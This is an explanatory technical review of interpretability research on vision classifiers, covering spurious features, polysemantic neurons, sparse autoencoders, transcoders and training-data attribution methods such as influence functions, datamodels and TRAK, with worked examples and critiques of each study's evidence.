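Păduraru and colleagues expect that a model that answers questions about pictures could learn the same association and report a fire truck when shown a firefighter. They did not test this, but in *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on five vision-language models, including Qwen-3.5-9B from 2026. One of their three image collections consists of ImageNet photographs from the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet. They used their own measure, so their results can't be compared with the AUC scores.

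Hosseini and colleagues used GPT-4 to list up to 32 things that might accompany each object. They then used an object detector to rank photographs by how clearly they showed each thing. Using three versions of the question, they asked the model being tested whether the object was in the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs, and compared its answers. They did this separately for photographs with and without the object.

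They found that all five models relied substantially on context. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0 per cent of the objects when the accompanying feature was present and 67.6 per cent when it was absent. These figures use the feature with the largest effect for each object, so a typical accompanying feature would matter less. Warning the models about the misleading features did not help much, although the same kind of warning had clearly improved GPT-4o's answers in the SpuriVerse tests.

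## A neuron for cat faces and car fronts, and how mixed neurons feed a class score

Neural PCA divides a class score among combinations of neurons. Single neurons are harder to work with because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. For example, hidden neuron 4e:55 in Inception V1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020, *Zoom In*).

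Olah and colleagues reject the explanation that the neuron detects something cats and cars share, such as two round shapes side by side, which could be eyes or headlights. The pictures they synthesised to activate the neuron show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. If the neuron responded only to two bright spots side by side, adding whiskers or fur would not have raised its activation. This is good evidence, but they have more for neurons that detect curves, where they list seven kinds of test, including setting the weights by hand to build a working copy.

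Polysemantic neurons make it hard to follow a computation through a network. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

### Mixed, varied and spurious

Olah and colleagues call any neuron that responds to several different cases "multifaceted", and they call it "polysemantic" only if the cases are unrelated. An output neuron can therefore produce very different pictures without being polysemantic. For example, the "grocery store" neuron responds to both rows of fruit and shop fronts, which are two appearances of one class. Hidden neurons can also combine related cases. In Inception V1, one group of neurons detects dog heads facing left and another detects those facing right. The two groups inhibit each other, and a later neuron responds to heads facing either way.

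A neuron for a spurious feature may have a single clear meaning, like the ResNet-50 neuron that responds to snow. That neuron causes trouble only because the "shovel" output neuron relies on it, so splitting up every polysemantic neuron would not remove the problem.

A polysemantic neuron can also cause errors unrelated to any correlation in the dataset. Car fronts rarely appear with cats, so they don't meet Neuhaus and colleagues' definition of a spurious feature for a cat class. They may still raise the cat score through a neuron like 4e:55, and counting the objects in the training photographs would not predict this. Some neurons, such as the VGG-16 channel that responds to watermarks, a puma's whiskers and spiders' webs, combine both problems.

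### Three features in two neurons

One layer of Inception V1 has a neuron that clearly detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads this feature over many neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They believe it lets the network store more features than it has neurons, as long as the features rarely occur together.

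An invented example shows how this works. Two neurons store three features, each either present or absent. A cat face activates neuron 1, a dog head activates neuron 2, and a car front activates both. Neurons in the next layer recover the features with simple sums, and negative results become zero:

- cat = neuron 1 − neuron 2
- dog = neuron 2 − neuron 1
- car = neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat | Dog | Car |
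|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both neurons are polysemantic, but the network still recovers each feature perfectly when it appears alone. When a cat and a dog appear together, the network detects a car instead. Larger layers have room for many more features. A layer with n neurons has only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

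### How a car front adds to a cat score

Suppose these two neurons feed an output neuron for "tabby cat", which has a weight of 4 for neuron 1. The "tabby cat" score for an image of a car depends on the output neuron's weight for neuron 2.

| Picture | Tabby score if the second weight is −4 | Tabby score if the second weight is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 4 |
| Dog | −4 | −1 |
| Car | 0 | 3 |

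If neuron 2 has a weight of −4, it cancels the points that the car adds to the tabby score through neuron 1. With a weight of −1, the car still adds 3 points, almost as many as a cat. Training might well stop at −1, because if the car classes already score much higher than "tabby cat" on every training photograph of a car, the remaining error is tiny and hardly changes the weight. A penalty on large weights also favours −1 over −4.

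The mistake would therefore stay hidden on ordinary photographs of cars and appear only when no other class scores above 3, perhaps for an unusual vehicle that resembles none of the car classes. A class's score depends on all its weights together, so a large weight on a polysemantic neuron is a reason to test a classifier, but does not prove that the unrelated feature affects its answers.

### Neurons that become mixed by accident

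Polysemantic neurons can form because a network has too few neurons for its features, as in superposition, but they can also form when there are plenty. The second case is called incidental polysemanticity. A network starts with random weights, so one neuron may happen to respond slightly to both dogs and aeroplanes. Training strengthens responses that are already useful. If training also favours having few active neurons, each feature tends to end up in the neuron that responded to it most at the start, and two features can end up in the same neuron.

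With n features and m neurons, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, each with a 1/m chance of starting out strongest in the same neuron. In a toy network that reproduces its input, about half of these collisions should survive training, which gives roughly n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, that is about 64 with 256 neurons and 4 with 4,096 neurons. Experiments over this range matched the formula well. By the same formula, an expected number below one would require more than 16,000 neurons.

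The toy network never received two features at once, so sharing a neuron did little harm to its performance. Nobody has shown how many collisions would remain if features often occurred together. A collision remains only if one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative, but the hidden neurons of most image classifiers cannot be negative. Inception V1's representation of cars fits superposition better, because the network spreads it over many neurons instead of one. Either explanation is possible for 4e:55.

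### An igloo in a corridor

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) used descriptions of hidden neurons to predict a classifier's mistakes. They studied a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, and described the 512 neurons in the last layer before the output neurons.

For their descriptions, they used photographs in which annotators had outlined objects, parts, colours and other things, using 1,105 different labels. They marked the areas where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5 per cent, then searched for a combination of labels that covered the same areas. They measured fit by dividing the overlap by the total area that either one covers. For example, if 100 pixels are marked for a unit, the label "water" covers 300 and 80 are in both, the fit of "water" is 80/320, or 0.25. If "water and not blue" excludes 200 of the water pixels outside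 the overlap, the fit rises to 80/120, or 0.67.

The search started with single labels, kept the ten best, and extended them one label at a time with "and", "or" and "not". Descriptions with one label had an average fit of 0.059, and ten-label descriptions had an average fit of 0.099. Even the longer descriptions left much of the units' behaviour unexplained.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged 31 per cent to be polysemantic. They could not just count the descriptions that contained "or", because a unit with such a description can respond to a single feature. For example, the unit that matched "cradle or bus or fire escape" responded to vertical rails, which the dataset had no label for.

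Mu and Andreas then looked for units that had a large weight for some class but a description that did not quite fit that class, and edited photographs to exploit the mismatch. One unit that contributes strongly to "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the network's prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". A unit for "swimming hole" responds to water that is not blue, and colouring the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto".

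They repeated the tests on an AlexNet, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161 trained on the same collection. The blue water misled many of the networks, which suggests a bias in the training photographs. The igloo misled only the ResNet-18. One would expect both results if networks learn the same correlations from the same photographs but mix unrelated features in different ways. The igloo is an imperfect example, because igloos and clean rooms are both mostly white and the unit may respond to something they share.

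The igloo worked fairly reliably at different sizes and positions, unless it was very small. Pasting in a street to get the answer "fire escape" was less reliable. Mu and Andreas present selected examples and no overall success rate, which shows that such predictions can be right, but not how often. They also warn against treating a description as proof of what causes a network's decisions.

The descriptions also cover only a unit's strongest activations, so a unit that responds strongly to cats and moderately to cars might look like a pure cat detector. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) address this in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* by dividing a unit's activations into several ranges and describing each range separately.

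### Separating the meanings by what drives the neuron

If cat faces and car fronts activate the same neuron, they probably do so through different neurons in the layer below. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, use this to split the neuron into "virtual" neurons with one meaning each. They take the 100 images that activate the neuron most, and for each image they calculate how much every neuron i in the layer below contributed:

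R_i = a_i × (∂a_k/∂a_i)

Here a_k is the activation of the polysemantic neuron, a_i is that of the lower neuron, and the second factor is the rate at which a_k changes with a_i. Suppose the layer below has one neuron for whiskers and one for car grilles. If the whisker neuron has an activation of 4 and a rate of 2 for a cat picture, the whisker contribution is 8, and the grille contribution might be 0.5. A car picture might have a whisker contribution of 0.5 and a grille contribution of 7. A clustering algorithm sorts the images into groups with similar contributions, and each group stands for one virtual neuron. To find out which meaning applies to a new image, one computes its contributions and chooses the closest group.

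Dreyer and colleagues tried this method on the penultimate layers of three ResNets trained on ImageNet. It separated shaggy dogs from mazes in one neuron, and lipstick from wild boar in another. A third neuron responded to white spots on both dark round objects and birds' wings.

An older method clusters the images by the activations of the neuron's own layer. Those activations depend on everything in the picture, so the method can separate images for irrelevant reasons. For example, one neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, but the layer's activations also varied with the aeroplanes or boats in the same photographs. Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the relevant part and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. PURE's groups were more uniform and more distinct from each other than the older method's.

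CLIP only approximates human judgement, and Dreyer and colleagues did not test the groups on people. The clustering algorithm also produces a preset number of groups, usually two, so it would split even a neuron with only one meaning. PURE leaves the network unchanged, so the output neurons still receive one number from a mixed neuron, whichever meaning produced it.

### Sparse autoencoders and a unit for hands

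PURE starts from a single neuron, which is inconvenient if a feature is spread over many. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions in the activations of a whole layer instead. It is a small additional network that learns to reproduce the layer's activations x using a large set of new units, only a few of which are active at a time:

z = TopK(Wx + b)

x̂ = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + …

The first step computes each unit's activation, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The second step multiplies each unit's direction (d_1, d_2, ...) by its activation and adds the results. Training adjusts W, b and the directions to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Other versions penalize the activations instead of keeping a fixed number of them. The learned directions form the sparse dictionary.

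In the example with two neurons, activations of (1, 1) could come from a cat and a dog or from a car. A cat and a dog require two active units and a car only one, so a limit of one active unit selects the car. This is usually correct if cats and dogs rarely appear together, but it is wrong for images that contain both.

Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025), in *BlueGlass*, trained a sparse autoencoder on Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects in a picture from a written description and draws boxes around them. For each unit, they looked at the 64 boxes in COCO photographs that activated it most. One unit responded to hands and was often active when the model predicted "knife" or "cell phone", even if the object was missing or hard to make out.

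The model may therefore use a hand as a shortcut for things that people hold, much as the 2015 network may have used an arm for a dumbbell. The unit seems to have a single meaning, so this would be a spurious feature rather than polysemanticity. But Nandigramwar and colleagues did not switch the unit off, so they did not rule out that it only detects hands, without making the model more likely to predict a phone.

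### Concept circuits in vision transformers

A sparse autoencoder describes one layer at a time and does not show how features in one layer produce those in the next. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, used cross-layer transcoders for this. In each layer of a vision transformer, the exchange of information between patches is called attention, and a small network called an MLP then processes each patch separately. A transcoder learns to imitate the MLPs. Its sparse units receive the input of the MLP in their own layer and help to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs in that layer and all later ones:

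ŷ_l = Σ_m D_m→l z_m, for m = 1 to l

Here z_m contains the unit activations in layer m, D_m→l contains the directions they add to layer l, and ŷ_l approximates layer l's MLP output. Unlike an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which reproduces activations, a transcoder reproduces a computation.

The connections between units follow directly from the learned weights. The raw weight from an earlier unit s to a later unit t is

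w_s→t = (Σ_l d_s,l) · e_t

where d_s,l is the direction that s adds to layer l, e_t is the direction that t responds to, and the sum covers the layers between them. Superposition can make this number large for units that have nothing to do with each other. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply it by the proportion of the data in which both units are active:

ŵ_s→t = P(s and t both active) × w_s→t

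For example, if s adds (2, 1) in total and t responds to (3, −1), the raw weight is 6 − 1 = 5. If s and t are active together 20 per cent of the time, the corrected weight is 0.2 × 5 = 1. A pair with a raw weight of 8 that is active together only 1 per cent of the time has a corrected weight of 0.08. Chen and colleagues call the units and their corrected weights a global concept circuit.

To test the circuits, the researchers chose 50 ImageNet classes at random. For each class, they replaced the activations of ten units with their averages, which removes the information the units carry about a particular image. The table shows the average accuracy for each way of choosing the units.

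| Units removed | CLIP | DINO | ViT trained on ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Ten with the highest corrected weights | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Ten with the highest raw weights | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Ten most often active together | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

Removing the units with the highest corrected weights lowered accuracy most in all three models. Random units are a weak comparison, since many of them may hardly be active for the class. The last row is a better comparison, and even there the difference is 28 points for CLIP, though only 10 for DINO. Removing random units raised CLIP's accuracy by 6 points, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

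### Graffiti and feeders again

Chen and colleagues also used the circuits to search for spurious features. For each class, they found the unit with the greatest influence on the class score and examined the earlier units connected to it. They flagged an earlier unit as spurious if it was strongly connected to the class unit but rarely active at the same time in photographs of the class. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, they flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", the same features that Neuhaus and colleagues had found with neural PCA.

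Chen and colleagues describe the discovery as automatic, and nobody had to label units as spurious in advance. The method still requires photographs of each class, which they took from three collections to reduce the bias of any one. A person also has to look at pictures to recognise that a unit represents graffiti. They report results for only two classes, both with known spurious features, so it is unclear how many false alarms a search of all 1,000 classes would produce.

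The search seems likely to produce false alarms. The raw weights were corrected because a large weight between units that are rarely active together is often meaningless, and the search looks for a similar pattern. The search could also miss real dataset correlations. Chen and colleagues classify a unit as "causal" if it is strongly connected to the class unit and often active with it. Ice hockey players appear in most photographs of "puck", so the method would probably classify a unit that detects them as causal.

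Chen and colleagues then tried to remove a spurious feature, using Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A linear classifier on top of CLIP's features correctly identified only 48 per cent of waterbirds on land. To find the responsible units, they traced circuits for individual pictures, using the same product of activation and rate of change as PURE, and compared the circuits for pictures with water and land backgrounds. Units in both circuits should represent the birds, so they kept these and replaced the activations of the other units in either circuit with averages.

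| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK sparse autoencoder | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Random active units | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.95 | 0.71 |

SpLiCE describes CLIP's last layer with words, and a person removes those that refer to land, such as "bamboo" and "forest". The transcoder did 11 points better without such a list, but someone still has to know that the background is the problem and which background each picture has. The results also leave out birds on water, so we can't tell whether the correction made the classification of landbirds there worse.

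Chen and colleagues acknowledge that transcoders capture attention only indirectly and that their global circuits do not fully represent cause and effect.

### Dictionaries that change from run to run

The units of a sparse dictionary help find shortcuts only if they reflect the network rather than random variation in the dictionary's training. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained sparse autoencoders several times on the same vision models, changing only the random seed. They matched each direction in one dictionary with a direction in another and measured how similar each pair was, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. For DINOv2, the average similarity was about 0.5.

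As a first approximation, they interpret this as half the concepts staying the same and half being new, but an average of 0.5 could also mean that most concepts changed somewhat. The second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in another, where the best match had a similarity of 0.58. An auditor might therefore find a spurious unit in one dictionary and miss it in another.

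Fel and colleagues responded with an archetypal version of the dictionary, in which every direction has to be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. A relaxed version allows small deviations. Dictionaries from different runs were then much more similar, and the relaxed version reproduced the activations about as well as ordinary sparse autoencoders.

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) dispute this result. The archetypal dictionaries in different runs had all started from the same directions, so they were identical before training. Brzozowski and Chung repeated the comparison on a language model with random starting points. After 50 million tokens, the average distance between two dictionaries, where 0 means identical, was about 0.35 for archetypal dictionaries and 0.17 for ordinary ones. They conclude that the shared starting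 point produced most of the agreement. Neither experiment shows whether the constraint helps with vision models under random starts. They also mention another method that has made dictionaries more consistent by linking how a unit detects a feature to the direction it adds.

### Dictionaries with random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the learned directions matter. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models but kept some parts random. In one version, each direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a similarity of at least 0.8. The table compares the best results from these restricted versions with those from fully trained autoencoders.

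| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability, as rated by a language model | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from few units | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

They also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Three of four types of sparse autoencoder reproduced 71 per cent of the variation but found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mostly the most common ones. Anyone using these autoencoders to look for shortcuts could therefore miss features such as bird feeders, which are common in hummingbird photographs but rare in ImageNet as a whole.

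Korznikov and colleagues say their work criticizes how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not the autoencoders themselves. Good scores on these tests don't establish whether the units are real features. For images, the only evidence is a visual comparison on CLIP. Some trained units in two of the four layers represented clearer concepts than random ones did, while many in the other two layers were ambiguous.

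A unit can also be unreliable within a single dictionary. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked whether units in language models stay active when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. For rare units, the chance of staying active fell from 65 to 50 per cent when the number of active units rose from 32 to 128. Rare units often barely make the selected set, so a small change can push them out. An extra training objective raised the chance by about 9 points. The study does not test image classifiers, where the equivalent would be a feeder unit that switches off when the photograph is cropped slightly differently.

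Experiments that change a network's answers partly address these criticisms. Chen and colleagues removed units and measured the effect on classification, which can't be measured from pictures alone. However, they compared the removed units with random units from the same trained transcoder, not with units from a transcoder that had random directions. Korznikov and colleagues note that their test would also work for transcoders, but they have not run it on them. If removing ten units from a transcoder with random directions also lowered CLIP's accuracy from 0.60 to about 0.22, the result would be little evidence that the learned units correspond to real concepts.

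## A snake concept traced back to its training images

Removing units from a trained network can show what the network uses, but not which training photographs it learned this from. Identifying those photographs requires knowing what the network would have learned without them. Retraining takes too long to repeat for every set of suspect images, and representer values and DualXDA cover only the last layer. Other methods estimate how removing images would affect the whole network, and in 2023 a group of researchers used one to look for the images behind a network's concept of a snake.

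### Changing the weight of one photograph

Instead of deleting an image outright, one can ask how the finished network would change if the image counted slightly more in training. Statisticians developed this idea, the influence function, in the 1970s and 1980s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to neural networks. The influence of a training image z on the error for a test image t is

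I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where L is the error on one image and ∇L is its gradient with respect to all the network's weights. H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training error. The factors have the following meanings:

- ∇L(z) is the pull of the training image on the weights. It is strong if the network still gets the image wrong, so odd or mislabelled images tend to have a large influence.
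- H⁻¹ accounts for the resistance of the other training images. If a shift in the weights would greatly increase their error, the pull has little effect.
- ∇L(t) translates the shift in the weights into a change in the error on the test image.

With n training images, deleting one means reducing its weight by 1/n, so the formula predicts that the test error changes by −I(z, t)/n.

A model with a single parameter w shows how accurate such estimates are. Its training values are 2, 4 and 9, and the error on each is half its squared distance from w. The best w is the average, 5. The value 9 has a gradient of 5 − 9 = −4 and the Hessian is 1, so the estimated shift in w from deleting it is −4/3, which gives 3.67. The true new average is 3. The estimate is poor because the deleted value was a third of the data. In this model, deleting a share p of the data shifts w by 1/(1 − p) times the predicted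 amount. The estimate is therefore almost exact for deleting one value in a thousand, but only half the true shift for deleting half the data.

A spurious feature usually appears in many photographs, so deleting groups of images matters more here than deleting single images. Koh and Liang left groups as an open question. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) added second-order terms to the formula, which made its predictions for groups more accurate in linear models.

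The derivation also assumes that the training error has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, which is not true of neural networks. Koh and Liang therefore tested the formula on a handwritten-digit classifier that had not fully converged. They deleted each of the 100 most influential images in turn and continued training. The predicted and actual changes in error had a correlation of 0.86, but the network had only 2,616 weights.

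They also compared two classifiers that recognised the same photograph of a fish. One was a support vector machine that compared pixels, and the training images that helped it were mostly similar-looking fish. The other was an Inception network with a newly trained last layer, and some of its most helpful training images showed dogs. Searching for training images that resemble a picture can therefore miss some of the ones that helped a classifier recognise it.

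### Three hundred thousand networks

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, took the opposite approach and retrained on an enormous scale. They repeatedly picked a random half of the training set, trained a network on it, and recorded the network's margin on a test image, meaning the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the margin from the list of included images:

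margin(S) ≈ θ_0 + Σ_i θ_i, for all images i in S

S is the chosen half, and θ_i estimates how much including image i adds to the margin. A penalty keeps most of the θ_i at or near zero. The regression for one test image is its datamodel, and the same pool of networks can supply datamodels for every test image.

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks this way on CIFAR-10, at about 17 seconds each. The regressions predicted the margins of networks trained on new random halves almost perfectly. When the team removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen images and retrained, the predicted and actual changes in margin had a correlation of 0.96.

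For about half of the 300 test images examined, removing at most 250 of the 50,000 training images was enough to make retrained networks misclassify the test image on average. The removed images were different for each test image.

### TRAK and its shortened gradients

Nobody can train 300,000 networks on ImageNet for each new question. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, get by with a handful to a hundred networks by replacing each one with a linear approximation:

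1. Train several networks, each on a random part of the training set.
2. For every training image, compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to all its weights. Close to its final weights, the network behaves roughly like a linear classifier that takes these gradients as input.
3. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which shortens it from millions of numbers to a few thousand. This random projection roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, which are all that the next step needs.
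4. Calculate the influence of each training image on this small linear classifier.
5. Average the results over the networks and set small scores to zero.

For training image i and test image t, the fourth step gives

τ_i(t) = φ(t)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ_i × (1 − p_i)

where φ(t) and φ_i are the shortened gradients of the two images, Φ contains those of all the training images, and p_i is the probability the network gives to the correct label of image i. The middle factor does the job of the inverse Hessian. A training image scores highly if it would change the network in much the same way as the test image and the network is still unsure about it. Representer values also combine a similarity with a remaining error, but TRAK measures the similarity through all the layers.

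### How well the scores predict retraining

A list of plausible-looking training images is weak evidence that an attribution method works, so Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score. They trained networks on 100 random halves of the training set and, for each half, added up the attribution scores of the included images. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the networks' actual outputs on a test image, so 1 means that the method ranked all the halves correctly.

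On CIFAR-10, TRAK scored about 0.36 with 100 networks. This was comparable to datamodels, with less than a hundredth of the computation, and far better than influence functions, but it left most of the variation unexplained. In a more direct test, Park and colleagues trained small CLIP models on captioned COCO photographs, then retrained them without the 400 training examples that TRAK ranked highest for a given picture and its caption. The similarity between the model's representations of the picture and the caption fell by 0.36 on average, compared with only 0.11 when they instead removed the 400 examples with the highest CLIP similarity.

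In *MAGIC*, the most accurate newer method, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) go back through every step of a training run and calculate exactly how the final output depends on each image's weight. They fix the random starting weights and the order of the images, so the result applies to one particular network rather than the average of many. When they deleted a random 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 and retrained, the predictions correlated at 0.96 with the true errors, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. The calculation requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the images' weights, so many standard training recipes need adjusting first.

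*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) builds on the method and describes its predictions of removal effects as near-perfect. *GUILD* (2026) uses the method to choose training data for imitation learning.

Other recent work tries to reduce the computation that attribution requires. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) records shortened gradients while a language model trains, which added 2.6 per cent to the training time of a model with a billion weights. It matched the quality of the best existing tool of its kind, but gradient-based attribution was no better than much simpler measures at finding mislabelled examples or planted backdoors. Because a backdoor is an artificial shortcut, this suggests that such tools may not be good at finding other shortcuts, although the test involved only language models.

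The same method can also score very differently on different tests. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (Ma and Nyarko, 2025) reports a linear datamodeling score of 0.49 on a small network for handwritten digits, but a correlation of only 0.02 with the effect of deleting single images. No other method in the comparison had a higher correlation. Deleting one image probably changes the network less than the randomness of training does.

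### Ten thousand images removed

All these methods explain an output, such as the score for one test picture. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) instead applied TRAK to a concept inside a network. They trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on a tenth of ImageNet, roughly 128,000 photographs. The networks classified about 45 per cent of the validation images correctly.

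To find the snake concept, Konz and colleagues trained a probe, a linear classifier on the activations of one layer, like the one that predicted the gorillas' sex. They trained it on all the reduced set's photographs from ImageNet's 17 snake classes and an equal number of others, 4,374 in total. They trained another probe to find a texture concept, the boundary between a finely patterned area and a smooth one, using the photographs that most activated Inception V1's neurons for this boundary.

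TRAK then scored each of the network's training images by its contribution to the probe's answers, averaged over the validation images. The highest-ranked images for the snake concept showed whole snakes for the deeper layers and snake-like textures for an early layer. The images for the texture concept included pomegranate seeds against a flat background and the stitching on a baseball.

Konz and colleagues removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 highest-ranked images, retrained the networks and fitted new probes to the layer in which both concepts had been clearest on average. The probes' accuracy did not change. It also did not fall when they limited each probe to a few neurons, which they had expected to make the probes more sensitive. They conclude that a network learns a concept from many images rather than from a few special examples.

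### Other explanations for the unchanged accuracy

The earlier worked example with a faint object and a strong scene shows why the conclusion is plausible. There, 90 per cent of the images show the usual combination of label and scene, and the scene weight is 0.53. Deleting a tenth of all the images, every one of them typical, lowers the weight only to 0.50, because most of the remaining images still show that combination. The 10,000 images that Konz and colleagues removed were about 8 per cent of their training set, so removing them might have had little effect even if the ranking had been perfect.

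The result is also consistent with the fragile predictions on CIFAR-10. A few hundred training images can determine how a network classifies one borderline picture even if they barely affect its average accuracy on a concept.

But the ranking may also have been poor. With 20 networks, TRAK scores for CIFAR-10 correlated only 0.19 with datamodel weights. Nautiyal measured a linear datamodeling score of just 0.029 for TRAK with five checkpoints on a two-class version of that dataset. Konz and colleagues also averaged the scores over the validation images, of which fewer than 2 per cent show snakes, so the ranking may largely reflect what helps the probe recognise images without snakes. Most images had nearly equal scores, as they note, so removing the top-ranked ones is not very different from removing images at random.

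The paper doesn't report how many of the removed images showed snakes, which would help to settle this. The networks' training set contained about 2,190 snake photographs. If they all ranked at the top, every one was removed, along with nearly 8,000 other pictures. If the probe still worked after that, the network must have learned the relevant features from pictures of other things. If most of the snakes stayed, the experiment hardly tested whether the network needs them. Removing all the snakes would be a useful comparison.

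Even that would not show directly what the network had learned about snakes, because Konz and colleagues left the probe's own training set unchanged, with more than 2,000 snake images. A network trained without snakes could still have learned to detect scales, curves and grass from images of lizards, hoses and meadows, and the probe could have combined these features into a snake detector. The gorilla study has the reverse limitation, since it removed images from the linear classifier's training set but did not retrain the network.

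The texture concept was also tested on only 20 validation images, so accuracy could change only in steps of 5 percentage points. Konz and colleagues add that this concept may be learnable from most photographs, since a probe that just detects the edges of objects might pass the test.

### Probes that have never seen the concept

When Konz and colleagues restricted a snake probe to a few neurons, nearly all of the highest- and lowest-ranked training images had a honeycomb-like texture that resembled scales. A probe that responds to this texture rather than to snakes themselves would still classify most snakes correctly, but it would also mistake a honeycomb for a snake.

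Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a probe can perform by relying on such correlates. They tested 148 object concepts, such as "horse" or "building", on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without it. They then trained a second probe, using as positive examples 50 photographs without the object that the first probe had wrongly classified as containing it.

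On new photographs, the ordinary probes were right 81 per cent of the time and those trained on mistakes 74 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical. For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations.

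The similarity of 0.62 is partly a result of the method, because the ordinary probe was used to select the other probe's training examples and so passed on some of its biases. Some mistakes may also reflect legitimate evidence, such as a cow's horse-like body. The 74 per cent accuracy is harder to dismiss because it shows that a probe can perform almost normally without training on any true examples. Konz and colleagues trained their snake probe on far more photographs, which may have made it more specific, but its accuracy alone cannot confirm this.

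If the probe responded to scales and undergrowth, many of the images from which the network learned its "snake concept" would contain no snakes, which also changes what the removal experiment could have found. A list of whole images does not show which of these features mattered.

### Which part of a training image mattered

Training feature attribution narrows the answer to a region of a training image. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, start by comparing the gradients of a training image z and a test image t:

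S(z, t) = ∇L(z) · ∇L(t) / (‖∇L(z)‖ ‖∇L(t)‖)

A score near 1 means a training step on z would also reduce the error on t, and a negative score means the step would increase that error. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients keeps images with large errors from dominating. Without this division, the same few outliers tend to rank highest for many test images.

Differentiating S with respect to the training image's pixels then gives a heatmap of where a small change to the image would most affect its score. Koh and Liang derived a similar quantity in 2017, but they used it to alter training images imperceptibly so that the retrained classifier made mistakes. DualXDA also produces heatmaps of training images, using the last layer's features instead of gradients for the network's weights.

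The heatmap for a training image depends on the test image. In a training photograph of a person with a dog, the heatmap highlighted the person when the test image showed a person, and the dog when it showed a dog. In another case, a network mistook a sheep for a dog. One of the training images that contributed most to the error contained both animals, and the heatmap highlighted the dog.

Bacha and George tested the heatmaps on 1,000 pairs of training and test images from CIFAR-10. In each pair, they kept only the highest-ranked pixels of the training image and replaced the rest with the dataset's average colour. They then took a training step on the altered image and measured how the error on the test image changed. As a control, they repeated the test keeping the same number of random pixels.

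| Pixels kept | Change in error, highest-ranked pixels | Change in error, random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The highest-ranked pixels reduced the error more at every level below 100 per cent, although the difference at 70 per cent could be due to chance. Bacha and George call this retraining, but it is a single extra step on one image. Gradient similarity measures almost the same thing by design. The test therefore supports the choice of pixels, but not the claim that the network learned what it did from them.

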